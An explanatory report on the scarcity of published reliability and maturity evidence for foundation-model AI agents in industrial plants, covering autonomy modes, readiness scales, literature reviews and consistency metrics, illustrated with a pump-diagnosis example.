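# Why there are still few reliability and maturity figures for AI agents in industrial operations

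## What AI agents do in industrial operations, and what a reliability claim needs

An AI agent is software that uses a foundation model to interpret a situation, choose actions and carry them out through tools such as databases, diagnostic programs or control-room software. Developers train foundation models on very broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The most familiar are large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. Companies and universities are now trying agents in factories, mines, power systems and process plants, where they read alarms, search maintenance records, diagnose faults and draft work orders. In some experiments, they also change equipment settings. Very few of the people who build these agents have published how often the agents fail in continuous use. The meaning of such a figure depends on where in the plant the agent works, how much it may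 do on its own, and what counts as a failure.

### The layers of a control system

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses the measurement and a target value, the set point, to calculate a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, then acts on the process. For a pump that feeds a cooling circuit, the sensor may measure flow, and the controller may speed up the motor whenever the flow drops below the set point. Operators watch the loop on screens and adjust the set point when production requires it. One loop can also supply the set point of another. Cycle times range from milliseconds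 to minutes.

Systems that supervise whole lines or sites sit above the loops, and systems that plan production sit above those. Engineers number these layers in more than one way. The table compares the levels of the ISA-95 standard with those of the Purdue model, another widely used scheme. The ISA-95 levels come from the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary*, and the Purdue levels come from *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, a guide by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies.

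| Layer | Typical equipment | Time scale | ISA-95 level | Purdue level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Set by the controller | 1 | 0 |
| Local control | Programmable logic controllers | Under a second | 2 | 1 |
| Supervision | SCADA systems, operator screens | Seconds to minutes | 3 | 2 |
| Operations management | Scheduling, maintenance and quality systems, data archives | Minutes to days | 3 | 3 |
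| Business planning | Enterprise planning software | Days to months | 4 | 4–5 |

A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system gathers readings from scattered equipment and lets an operator control it from one place. SCADA is at level 3 in one scheme and level 2 in the other, so "an agent at level 3" is ambiguous unless its builders name the equipment it connects to. Plants with dangerous processes may also have a safety system, which detects unsafe conditions and returns the process to a safe state.

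### Where agents work today

An agent's response time largely determines where it can be used. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype that answers dispatchers' questions at an operating site of the mining company Eramet. One language model takes the question and delegates parts of it to other agents, which compute equipment effectiveness or haulage cycle times from the site's records. Four representative questions took between 70 and 130 seconds each, with a median of 90, and most of that time went into the first model's final write-up. Four questions are far too few to show how much response times vary, but they are enough to show that the system is too slow for a control loop that must correct a motor within milliseconds. Guerin and colleagues therefore leave hard real-time control to the SCADA and programmable-logic layer.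 They claim only that the agents can answer within minutes, which suits performance reviews that typically take place every one to two hours.

Minutes are often soon enough. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, a Honeywell control-room assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, as BIC Magazine reported in *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, and left the response to the operators. (Five correct forecasts, without the number of false ones beside them, are weak evidence of reliability.)

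According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the operational layers typically use predictive machine-learning models, while LLMs typically work on the business networks above them, potentially with data exported from the plant. Researchers have put LLMs closer to the equipment. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on LLM agents that respond to faults, surveys designs in which the model reads event messages from a production line and issues scheduling or control actions. It also covers experiments in which the model picks a thermostat or fan setting at every time step. That loop can tolerate a slow controller because a building warms slowly.

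Claims about agents' speed need some care. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications and coded 27 of the systems as capable of real-time response. The review accepted the publications' own use of "real-time", although several gave no response time and in some the fast part was a sensor-monitoring module, not the agent.

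An AI agent's typical job is currently coordination, TechTarget argues. The agent checks whether a spare part is in stock, finds a free technician, routes the work order and flags what a person should review. Vendors plan to go further. According to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in October 2026 that they would develop agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with plant staff keeping control of critical decisions. How much these agents would do on their own depends on whether they initiate actions or only recommend them, and on which decisions count as critical.

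### What counts as an industrial agent

Henkel and colleagues used a definition with three requirements to decide which publications to include. The agent must be an encapsulated piece of hardware or software with specified objectives in an industrial system; "encapsulated" means that other components interact with it through its interface and have no direct access to its internal state. It must be able to act autonomously, beyond generating text. And a foundation model must be central to how it interprets context, makes decisions, and selects and executes actions.

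The last requirement separates these systems from the older software agents that engineers have built for factories for decades, mostly from fixed rules or optimisation routines. In the Contract Net Protocol, for example, one agent announces a task, others submit bids, and the first agent awards the job to the best bidder. An engineer can read the rules of such a system and work out what it will do. An agent built on a foundation model can handle a technician's scribbled note or a badly formatted alarm list, which the older agents could not, but it may produce different outputs from the same input on different runs.

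The tasks given to agents have changed along with the method. Henkel and colleagues compared the 88 publications in their review with 145 from an earlier review of conventional agents and digital twins (software replicas of equipment). Planning fell from 35.6% of stated purposes to 6.5%, while helping users rose from zero to 30.9%. Only three of the 88 systems negotiated. Differences between the two sets of publications may explain part of the shift. Henkel and colleagues also suggest that planning declined partly because foundation models hallucinate and give unstable results. If so, unreliability affects which tasks agents are given.

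The requirement of autonomous action is meant to exclude chat assistants. Under this definition, a system that fetches a pump's vibration data, runs a diagnosis and files a work order is an agent, but a chatbot that explains from the manual how the pump works is not. Henkel and colleagues concede that conversational search tools are borderline. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, use a broader definition. The first of their five capability levels covers software that retrieves documents or writes reports on instruction while a person makes every final decision. The definition affects any failure statistic, because a count that combines document searches with valve commands doesn't show how often either fails.

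Vendors also use the word "agent" for reinforcement-learning controllers. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa's "AI agents" control part of the gas treatment. Engineer Live, in *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, reports savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs acid gas. These agents learned a control strategy by trial and error in a simulator. They act through the plant's existing control system, and its interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous states) remain in force. Their record is not evidence about agents that reason in language.

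### Three autonomy modes at one pump

Suppose a plant has a cooling-water pump with a standby beside it, and the running pump's vibration begins to change. A damaged rolling bearing produces small impacts as its balls pass the damaged spot, at a frequency that depends on which part is damaged. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) describes a system that turns these frequencies into text for a language model, then classifies the fault (inner race, outer race, ball or cage), grades its severity and recommends maintenance. An agent could combine these results with the other records listed in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026): the manufacturer's alerts, statistical anomalies, engineers' work requests, and past repairs and replacements.

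The autonomy mode determines what happens after the diagnosis. Guerin and colleagues distinguish three modes, and a plant can choose one separately for each agent and each class of situation.

In suggestion mode, the agent reports a probable outer-race fault, shows the readings behind it and proposes switching to the standby pump and replacing the bearing within the week. An engineer decides what to do, and people carry out the work. In approval mode, the agent prepares the work order and the switch-over command and sends them once the engineer agrees. In automatic mode, the agent acts alone, but it can take only reversible actions that the plant has authorised beforehand. It might request extra vibration readings, open a work order or start the standby pump. It has to refer anything irreversible to a person.

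The last restriction is only as strong as its enforcement. In the Eramet prototype, the autonomy settings themselves enforce it. Guerin and colleagues have specified an independent layer of health and safety rules, but the prototype does not yet enforce those rules while running. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a cautious way to begin with automation, which limits automated maintenance reports to well-identified, repetitive faults such as broken cables and sensors and leaves worn bearings to analysts.

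The mode also changes what a reliability figure measures. In suggestion mode, a wrong diagnosis does damage only if the engineer accepts it, so the figure depends partly on the engineer's vigilance. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it. In automatic mode, the agent acts on the equipment without the engineer checking the diagnosis first. A failure rate from a trial in suggestion mode therefore can't simply be applied to automatic mode, even if the software is the same.

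### Capability, reliability, safety and maturity

Discussions of industrial agents often confuse four properties, including capability and reliability. Capability is whether the agent can do the task, such as naming the fault from a clean recording of a damaged bearing. Reliability is whether it keeps doing so, month after month, under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) goes further, treating properties such as consistency between runs and robustness to changed conditions as independent of capability, so that a more capable model does not automatically make a more reliable agent. A better model will presumably often help, but the plant still has to measure whether it did.

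Safety concerns what happens when the agent fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the word for physical safety, meaning harm to people or property. An agent that misjudges every fifth bearing is unreliable, but it is fairly safe if it can only write to a log that an engineer checks. An agent that handles a thousand switch-overs correctly and then restarts a pump while a mechanic is working on it is unsafe despite its high success rate. Permissions, interlocks and people determine much of the outcome, which is why the two agencies call for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

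Maturity is how far a system has been proven in use. Engineers commonly grade it on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. Ren and colleagues judge industrial applications to be at an early stage and often dependent on predefined workflows. A mature system is not necessarily reliable, since a plant can run an agent for two years without counting its mistakes. The reverse problem is more common in research, where a prototype does well on recorded data but has never been tested on working equipment.

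### The three parts of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues hold that a statement about reliability means something only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence.

The failure definition sets out in advance which outcomes and actions count as failures. For the pump agent, the obvious ones are a missed fault, the wrong fault type and a false alarm that stops a healthy pump. Pan and colleagues would add unacceptable conduct, such as acting without authorisation, even when the diagnosis is right. They also count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure. The definition has to cover the whole system, as one of their examples shows. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. The technician has then carried out the wrong repair, although no single component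 appears to have failed.

Abstaining is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent recognises that its information is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That is plainly right for a pump with a loose sensor, but under this definition an agent that handed over every case would never fail. The definition therefore needs a limit. For example, it could count as a failure when an agent refers a case even though the fault is clear and the sensor is working, or when it answers after the engineer had to decide.

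The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which the claim holds: which pumps, at what speeds and loads, with which sensors, tools and users, and in which autonomy mode. Two agents could each diagnose 90 of 100 recorded faults correctly, with one missing scattered cases and the other missing every fault on slow-running pumps. Despite having the same score, the second agent would be useless at a plant full of slow-running pumps.

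Evidence comes from tests before deployment and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it applies to one exact configuration. When someone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow, Pan and colleagues require a record of the change and a new test of whatever it affects, because the old results may no longer hold. The pump agent would need both if the supplier updated the model or if a new edition of the maintenance manual were added to the database it searches.

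A reliability claim for the pump agent might read like this, with invented figures. Between January and June, the plant called on version 4 of the agent 3,000 times in approval mode, on centrifugal pumps running at 1,000 to 3,000 revolutions per minute with working vibration sensors, and the agent failed 12 times by the written definition. An engineer can check or dispute that claim, or find that it doesn't cover her own pumps. By contrast, PARAM detected anomalies effectively in experiments on bearing-vibration datasets. This is evidence of capability, but it does not show how often the system would send a technician to the wrong bearing in a year of service.

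## What the published evidence consists of

PARAM is a prototype with no published record of service in a plant, which is typical of published research on industrial agents. The best evidence of how common this is comes from Henkel and colleagues, who graded the 88 publications in their review by how close each system had come to real use. Three quarters describe laboratory prototypes or early validation.

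### The 88 publications

The search on 8 September 2025 covered four databases of papers and preprints and returned 2,341 distinct records from 2020 onwards. To be included, a publication had to meet the review's definition of an agent and describe a concrete application, implementation or case study. A language model scored each title and abstract for relevance. Henkel and colleagues set the cut-off using samples they had annotated themselves, checked some of the rejected records by hand, and assessed the full texts of the remaining records. Of the 88 publications included, 80 date from 2024 or 2025.

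The grades use technology readiness levels (TRLs), grouped into three bands.

| Band | TRL | What it covers | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1–3 | Basic principles to proof of concept | 14 | 15.9% |
| Development | 4–6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 | 75.0% |
| Deployment | 7–9 | System prototype to operational use | 8 | 9.1% |

"Deployment" here includes prototypes demonstrated in an operational setting (TRL 7, the lowest level in that band), so at most eight systems are in regular use.

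"Industrial" is also used broadly here. The largest group, with 34 publications, covers power grids and energy management but also cloud computing, telecommunications and transport. Another 28 concern engineering and design, such as laying out circuits or running simulations. Only 19 deal with production and manufacturing control, seven with logistics and one with mining. Far fewer than 88 publications therefore offer evidence about agents near pumps and valves.

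The shift from planning and scheduling towards user assistance also looks different when counted by publication. Henkel and colleagues compare the systems with the older agents using shares of 230 purpose labels, since one system can have several purposes. Of the 88 systems, 71 assist users, 36 monitor something, 23 control something, 15 still plan and 11 still schedule.

Henkel and colleagues also collected the limitations reported in the publications, 308 mentions in all. Limited generalisation and real-world validity came first, with 44 mentions (14.3%), covering simulation-only tests, proofs of concept and single-site case studies. Hallucination and instability had 33 mentions, as did poor or scarce data, and computing cost and latency had 29. Misused tools and plans that would not execute had 17, but these may matter most for an agent that can write to equipment. The counts partly depend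 on how openly limitations were reported, since at most 44 publications, half of the set, mentioned limited real-world validity, while 80 fell short of the deployment band.

Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that their readiness figures are uncertain. They often had to infer the level from a description of the evaluation because the publication didn't state one. A test on a simulated production line could be rated as a proof of concept (TRL 3) or as laboratory validation (TRL 4), and that choice moves the publication from one band to the next. The selection criteria also excluded purely conceptual papers, which would have added to the lowest band. Companies that run agents successfully may publish nothing about them, for reasons such as confidentiality, which would leave the highest band undercounted.

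The 9.1% is therefore a share of publications and is no basis for estimating how many plants run an agent. It is also more than a year old, and the Eramet prototype, for example, appeared after the search.

### What a readiness level leaves out

NASA developed readiness levels to record whether a technology has been shown to work on paper, in a laboratory, in a realistic environment or in operation. The setting matters for an agent that diagnoses pump faults, because a correct diagnosis on a working pump is better evidence than one on a dataset. But a readiness level does not measure how often the agent gets the diagnosis wrong.

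Suppose two pump agents have both reached TRL 9. One drafts diagnoses for an engineer to read and is wrong one time in ten. The other starts the standby pump by itself and errs once in ten thousand demands. They share a level, although no plant would treat them alike. The scale also doesn't specify how long a demonstration must last, so one in a working plant could count as TRL 7 whether it lasted an afternoon or six months. It also has no rule that lowers an agent's level after a version change until someone has retested the agent.

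To help a plant decide how far to trust an agent, a maturity scale would have to add the details of a reliability claim, including the number of failures, the autonomy mode and the exact version, along with how long the agent had been in use. It should also record who produced the evidence, because a vendor's description of a safeguard is worth less than an outsider's test of it.

### Scales made for agents

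Ren and colleagues propose the most obviously industrial scale. Its five levels are tool assistance, task execution, expertise in a whole scenario, autonomy across several processes, and self-evolution, in which agents improve their own knowledge and strategies from experience. At the third level, people generally still confirm safety-critical operations. The levels describe how much autonomy and complexity an agent can handle. They help describe what kind of agent a plant has bought, but an agent could be classed at the fourth level without anyone having counted its mistakes.

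*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) comes closer to a scale of evidence. It covers manufacturing systems that combine language models with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several controllers learn by trial and error to work together. Level 1 is simulation only. Level 2 is validation in a digital twin of a specific physical system, with an estimate of the gap between the twin and reality. Level 3 is a limited trial on physical hardware, and Level 4 is ongoing use in live production with reported outcomes such as throughput or downtime. Level 5 adds formal certification for a safety-critical role.

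Eight of the nine works they scored were at Level 1. The ninth reached Level 3 with tabletop robots that formed patterns, which is not a manufacturing task. None of the nine had run in a factory. These results are compatible with the higher ones from Henkel and colleagues, who placed 75% in the middle of their scale. A reviewer may accept a good simulation as laboratory validation on the readiness scale, whereas simulation always gets the lowest level on this one. The sample is also small and specialised.

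Level 4 improves on readiness levels by requiring continuous operation, but throughput and downtime do not measure how often an agent fails. A line's output could rise even while its operators corrected the agent several times a shift.

Autonomy needs separate treatment because a plant can run the same agent in different modes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels according to the role left to the user. Its running example uses the same model, tools and request at every level, which shows that designers can choose how autonomous an agent is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar idea to organisations, where an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not settle how much autonomy to allow it. However, most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and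 benchmarks. An agent could therefore earn a high autonomy grade by solving hard problems, which does not prove that a plant can let it run a pump unsupervised.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in grading the evidence as well as the agent. It covers 40 capabilities of one released version of an agent, such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether actions with real-world effect wait for a person's approval. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the evidence behind that rating. The evidence grades rise from documentation through code, the developer's own test runs and tests that others can repeat, to tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor. The overall result is a level from 0 to 7. If a pump agent's manual were the only evidence that the agent waits for the engineer's approval, it would count as the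 weakest kind of documented evidence, however good the mechanism was.

Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public agent repositories using only code and documentation. Levels above 2 require proof from actual runs that the safety behaviours work, so no repository could go higher. Seventeen reached level 1, one reached level 2, and the remaining 12 got no level because the language models used as judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when they saw different evidence. A repository's level may thus depend heavily on which files an assessor opens.

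The scale's thresholds also rest on the developers' judgement, nobody has validated the levels, and the agents were not industrial. Naik and colleagues advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment or to predict incidents. Their expiry rules would suit a plant well, though. A result applies to one version and lapses with the next release, and after twelve months it must be reassessed before reuse.

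Many other maturity models grade the organisation. *The CASE Framework* (2026), on agent governance in companies, points out that such models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. A company could have an approval committee and a complete register of its agents and still use an agent that misreads slow-running pumps.

The table shows which of the missing items the levels of four scales take into account.

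| Scale | Setting of the test | Length of use | Degree of autonomy | Exact version | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness levels | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bahrpeyma and Reichelt | Yes | Partly, from Level 4 | No | No | No |
| Naik and colleagues | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

### What practitioners report

Interviews and surveys could cover systems that nobody has written up, but most of the people interviewed so far work outside plants. TechTarget says that few industrial agents have reached production, and cites a qualitative study from 2026 without naming it. The study is probably *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), whose findings match the barriers TechTarget lists, including verification, outputs that vary between runs, domain-specific context and qualification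 standards. If so, TechTarget has applied interviews about software development to factories and warehouses.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed each company on a scale from 0 to 5, according to its most advanced practice in production. Seven companies were at Level 1, where staff use AI assistants. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs. One was at Level 3, with several agents sharing work under human direction. Nobody reported production use at Level 4, where agents generate complete software, or at Level 5, where they also monitor and repair it. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, which favoured people already interested in AI, and relied on their own accounts of what their companies did.

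In one case relevant to industrial safety, a company in a safety-regulated field built an experimental group of agents that broke malfunction scenarios into parts, assessed their severity and produced a table of requirements. Safety-related use required documented limits on the system's behaviour, which the company could not supply because the system's outputs varied. Safety engineers at a refinery would presumably want the same documentation.

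*Agentic AI in Industry* also describes people checking almost everything that agents produce at Level 2. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a systematic review of agents in software development, suggests why some tasks have still moved ahead of others. Industrial use is most mature in testing, deployment and maintenance, where running the software shows whether the output was right. Plants rarely get feedback this quickly. An engineer may not learn whether an agent identified the correct bearing fault until a technician removes the bearing, which may never happen.

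The largest of these studies, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), has a broader scope. It surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 interview-based case studies between April and November 2025. Its main survey results are based on the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot, though many questions received far fewer than 86 answers. Finance, technology and corporate services dominated, and the respondents came largely through events, an online course and networks connected with the researchers.

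These teams mostly rely on people to find mistakes. Of the 31 that answered a question on evaluation methods, 74% used human checking, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules (they could choose more than one). In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers) and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in use. Of the 60 that reported how many steps their agents run unaided, 68% allowed at most ten before a person intervened.

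Reliability was the main difficulty in development. The teams coped by restricting the agents, for example by giving them read-only access or testing their changes in an isolated environment. A low incident count from such a system would reflect the restrictions as much as the agent's reliability. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues list 13 findings, none of which is a failure rate. A team whose experts already approve or correct every output could calculate one by writing down what counts as a failure and counting the corrections and approvals.

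*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) reports a more recent survey of large enterprises by Dynatrace, a company that sells monitoring software. The survey found that about half of agent projects were still at the proof-of-concept or pilot stage and that people verified 69% of the agents' decisions. The finding on human checking matches the academic studies, but the survey too covers enterprises in general. No comparable survey of factories, mines or process plants seems to have been published.

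Di Maggio (2025) reviewed the literature on AI agents for maintenance in *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* and found it fragmented, without shared benchmarks. He sees near-term value in agents that supply information and support decisions, and argues that more autonomy would require stronger governance and better safety evidence. He cites one report from the oil and gas industry that gives a 20% rise in operational productivity after engineers began using tools based on language models. Such figures from industry are rare, but this one measures a benefit and does not show how often the tools were wrong.

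### Which measures the papers use

Even a well-tested agent may lack the measurements a plant needs. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviews 84 academic and industry papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025, and records which types of measure each contained.

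| Type of measure | Examples | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Task success, accuracy, response time | 83% |
| Safety and governance | Failure analysis, error recovery, explainability | 53% |
| Human-centred | Trust, usability, fit with existing work | 30% |
| Economic | Savings, return on investment | 30% |
| Technical and human-centred together | | 15% |
| Any measurement over time | | 5% |

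The last row matters most for reliability in continuous use, and it represents about four papers. The 53% for safety is probably too high, because a paper counted toward a category if it met any one of the criteria. An explainability score could therefore count as a safety measure even if the researchers had never recorded a dangerous action.

The breakdown by type of paper is inconsistent. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, which cannot average to the 83% they give overall. The human-centred shares have the same problem. Perhaps the percentages use different denominators. The general imbalance is too large for an error of this size to explain, but the exact figures should be treated with caution.

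As a remedy, they suggest combining four scores, each from 0 to 1, into a single measure of real-world effectiveness, U. The scores are technical performance (T), human factors (H), stability over time (R) and fit with the context (C). With the example weights that they give for high-stakes uses:

U = 0.3T + 0.25H + 0.2R + 0.25C

The formula does take time into account, but it lets high scores make up for a very low one. An agent with perfect marks for everything except stability, where it scored zero, would still get 0.8. Naik and colleagues avoid this by setting minimum requirements, so an agent that fails one of the essential safety checks cannot rise above a certain level, whatever its other ratings. A plant has good reason to prefer minimum requirements, because a polished interface doesn't make up for an agent that deteriorates after three months.

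The tests that researchers share have similar gaps. Kehkashan, Abdullah and Al-Shamayleh, in a 2026 review in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, examined 15 widely used benchmarks, mostly for software, web tasks and general problem-solving. Thirteen measured only whether the agent completed the task. None included safety or security in its score, and none included cost in its main evaluation. Under such scoring, an agent that correctly diagnosed a pump fault after needlessly stopping two healthy pumps would receive full marks.

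Kehkashan and colleagues conclude that poor evaluation, more than any lack of capability, is the main obstacle to reliable deployment. A count of what benchmarks leave out can't establish this. It shows that an agent can score well and still behave unsafely or wastefully, but not how often this happens or whether better tests would prevent it.

Researchers could close some of these gaps by reporting more about the tests they already run. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt's checklist for manufacturing controllers includes how long the evaluation lasted, how many times researchers repeated each trial and how much the results varied between runs. For response time, it includes the slowest 5% and 1% of cases and the share of missed deadlines, because one late response can stop a production line while barely changing the average. The checklist is less exact about wrong decisions, since a researcher could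 complete its entry for "failure and fallback behavior" with a description and no count.

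## Measuring whether an agent behaves the same way each time

A test is easy to repeat on recorded data. A plant could keep the sensor data, repair records and operator's request from a past bearing fault and have the pump agent diagnose it five times. If the agent diagnoses an outer-race fault four times and a cage fault once, a single test would probably have missed the cage diagnosis. A live pump can't be used for this check because it never returns to exactly the same state. At the Eramet prototype's median of 90 seconds per answer, five runs on each of 100 recorded faults would take about twelve and a half hours.

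*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes twelve metrics, ten of which fall into three groups. Consistency is how closely repeated runs of the same task match in result, steps and cost. Robustness is how little the success rate drops when tools fail, data change format or someone rewords the request. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. The other two metrics cover broken rules and their severity, and the researchers exclude both from the overall score. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

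| Metric | Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | Several runs per task, each marked right or wrong |
| Consistency of action mix | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each action occurs | Logged actions |
| Consistency of action order | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the longer length | Logged actions, in order |
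| Resource consistency | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean | Time, cost and number of calls per run |
| Fault robustness | Success rate with injected faults ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 | Normal runs and runs with faults |
| Environment robustness | The same ratio, with renamed or reformatted data | Normal runs and runs with changed formats |
| Prompt robustness | The same ratio, with reworded requests | Normal runs and runs with rewordings |
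| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate | Confidence and result for each task |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence | Confidence and result for each task |
| Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | Confidence and result for each task |

### Two agents with the same success rate

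Suppose two agents each diagnose 100 recorded pump faults five times, and each gets 80% of its 500 diagnoses right. Agent A is right in four of the five runs on every fault. Agent B is right every time on 80 faults and wrong every time on the other 20.

Their outcome consistency scores differ. Agent A has p = 0.8 on every fault, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Agent B has a p of either 1 or 0 on each fault, and both values give 1, so it scores 1.0. An agent that succeeds in exactly half its runs on every task gets the lowest possible score, 0.

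Agent B is easier to manage. An engineer who reviews its 20 failures may find that they all involve slow-running pumps, and can then exclude those pumps from the operating envelope. Agent A's errors are spread over every fault, so the engineer can't exclude them this way. However, if each agent's runs are independent, running it three times and taking the majority answer would raise agent A's success rate from 80% to about 90%, but would not improve agent B's.

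All-of-k success, written pass^k, also shows the difference. It is the chance that all k runs succeed. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the agent will probably make at least one mistake in ten attempts. Agent A would get all five runs on a given fault right with a probability of 0.8^5, or about 0.33. For agent B, the probability is 0.8 for a fault picked at random, however many times the test repeats it.

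Developers sometimes instead quote pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For agent A, pass@5 is over 0.999. The figure is useful if someone can recognise the right answer among the five, but an engineer with five conflicting bearing diagnoses often can't.

Agent B's advantage also depends on whether the same faults recur at the plant. If ten different faults are drawn at random, each agent has an 80% chance of getting any one right and about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that failures are independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. A second agent that checks the first may therefore catch far fewer mistakes than the two error rates suggest.

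Outcome consistency doesn't measure whether an agent succeeds, so an agent that always fails scores 1.0. On a test of airline customer service, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 20.5% of runs but scored 0.76 for consistency, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 71.8% but scored 0.66, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. The metric also treats all wrong answers alike. If the fault is in a bearing's outer race, an agent that diagnoses a cage fault on Monday and an inner race fault on Tuesday still counts as perfectly consistent.

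Five runs also make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. An agent with an even chance of being right or wrong on each run should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2. The expected excess is 4p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs, where p is the agent's chance of being right, so with 20 runs this agent's excess would fall to 0.05. A plant that wants to predict future behaviour should either do more runs or subtract the excess.

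The formula has changed since the first public version of the paper, which used an estimate of variance that was too large for pass-or-fail data. As a result, every task with mixed results scored zero, and Agent A would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, four readers independently spotted the mistake. Outcome-consistency figures from the early version are not comparable with the current ones.

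### Steps, time and cost

An agent can reach the same diagnosis by different routes in two runs. The trace, which is the logged sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and actions, shows the difference. In one run, the pump agent reads the vibration data, searches the repair history and then opens the manual. In another, it does the first two steps in reverse order. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the score for mix is 1.0. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in a list of three, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

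The order hardly matters here, but it does when an agent switches from a damaged pump to a standby. If the agent starts the standby, stops the damaged pump and then opens a work order, the cooling water keeps flowing. Stopping the damaged pump before starting the standby interrupts the flow, yet this swap gets the same score of 0.33. A plant would do better to write down which steps must precede which, count every breach, and use the general score only as a prompt to read the traces.

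Resource consistency compares the spread of time or cost across runs with the average. If four runs take 60 seconds and one takes 160, the mean is 80 seconds and the standard deviation is 40. The ratio is therefore 0.5, which gives a score of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The same score could come from many small variations or one long stall, so an operator waiting for an answer would learn more from the slowest cases, which Bahrpeyma and Reichelt include in their checklist.

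Anyone who calculates these scores first has to decide which runs to compare and which formula to use. Princeton University's *Methodology* compares the steps of successful runs only. For action mix, it uses the square root of the difference measure in the paper's formula, which gives lower scores for the same runs. For resources, the paper compares only successful runs, while *Methodology* includes failures. An agent that answers quickly when it succeeds but runs until a timeout when it fails would therefore look steady under the paper's rule and erratic under *Methodology*'s.

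### Renamed tags, missing readings and reworded requests

The robustness metrics are ratios. If the pump agent diagnoses 90% of recorded faults correctly under normal conditions and 81% after some change, its score for that change is 0.9.

Environment robustness measures whether an agent behaves the same way when the format of its data changes but the meaning doesn't. The researchers renamed data fields, changed times from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and wrapped responses in an extra layer of structure. In a plant, a control system upgrade might rename a sensor tag from PUMP_101_VIB to P101.Vibration, or the data archive might start reporting vibration in inches per second. A reading of 7.1 millimetres per second would then become 0.28. If the agent ignores the new unit and applies the old limit, it will pass a pump that needs attention.

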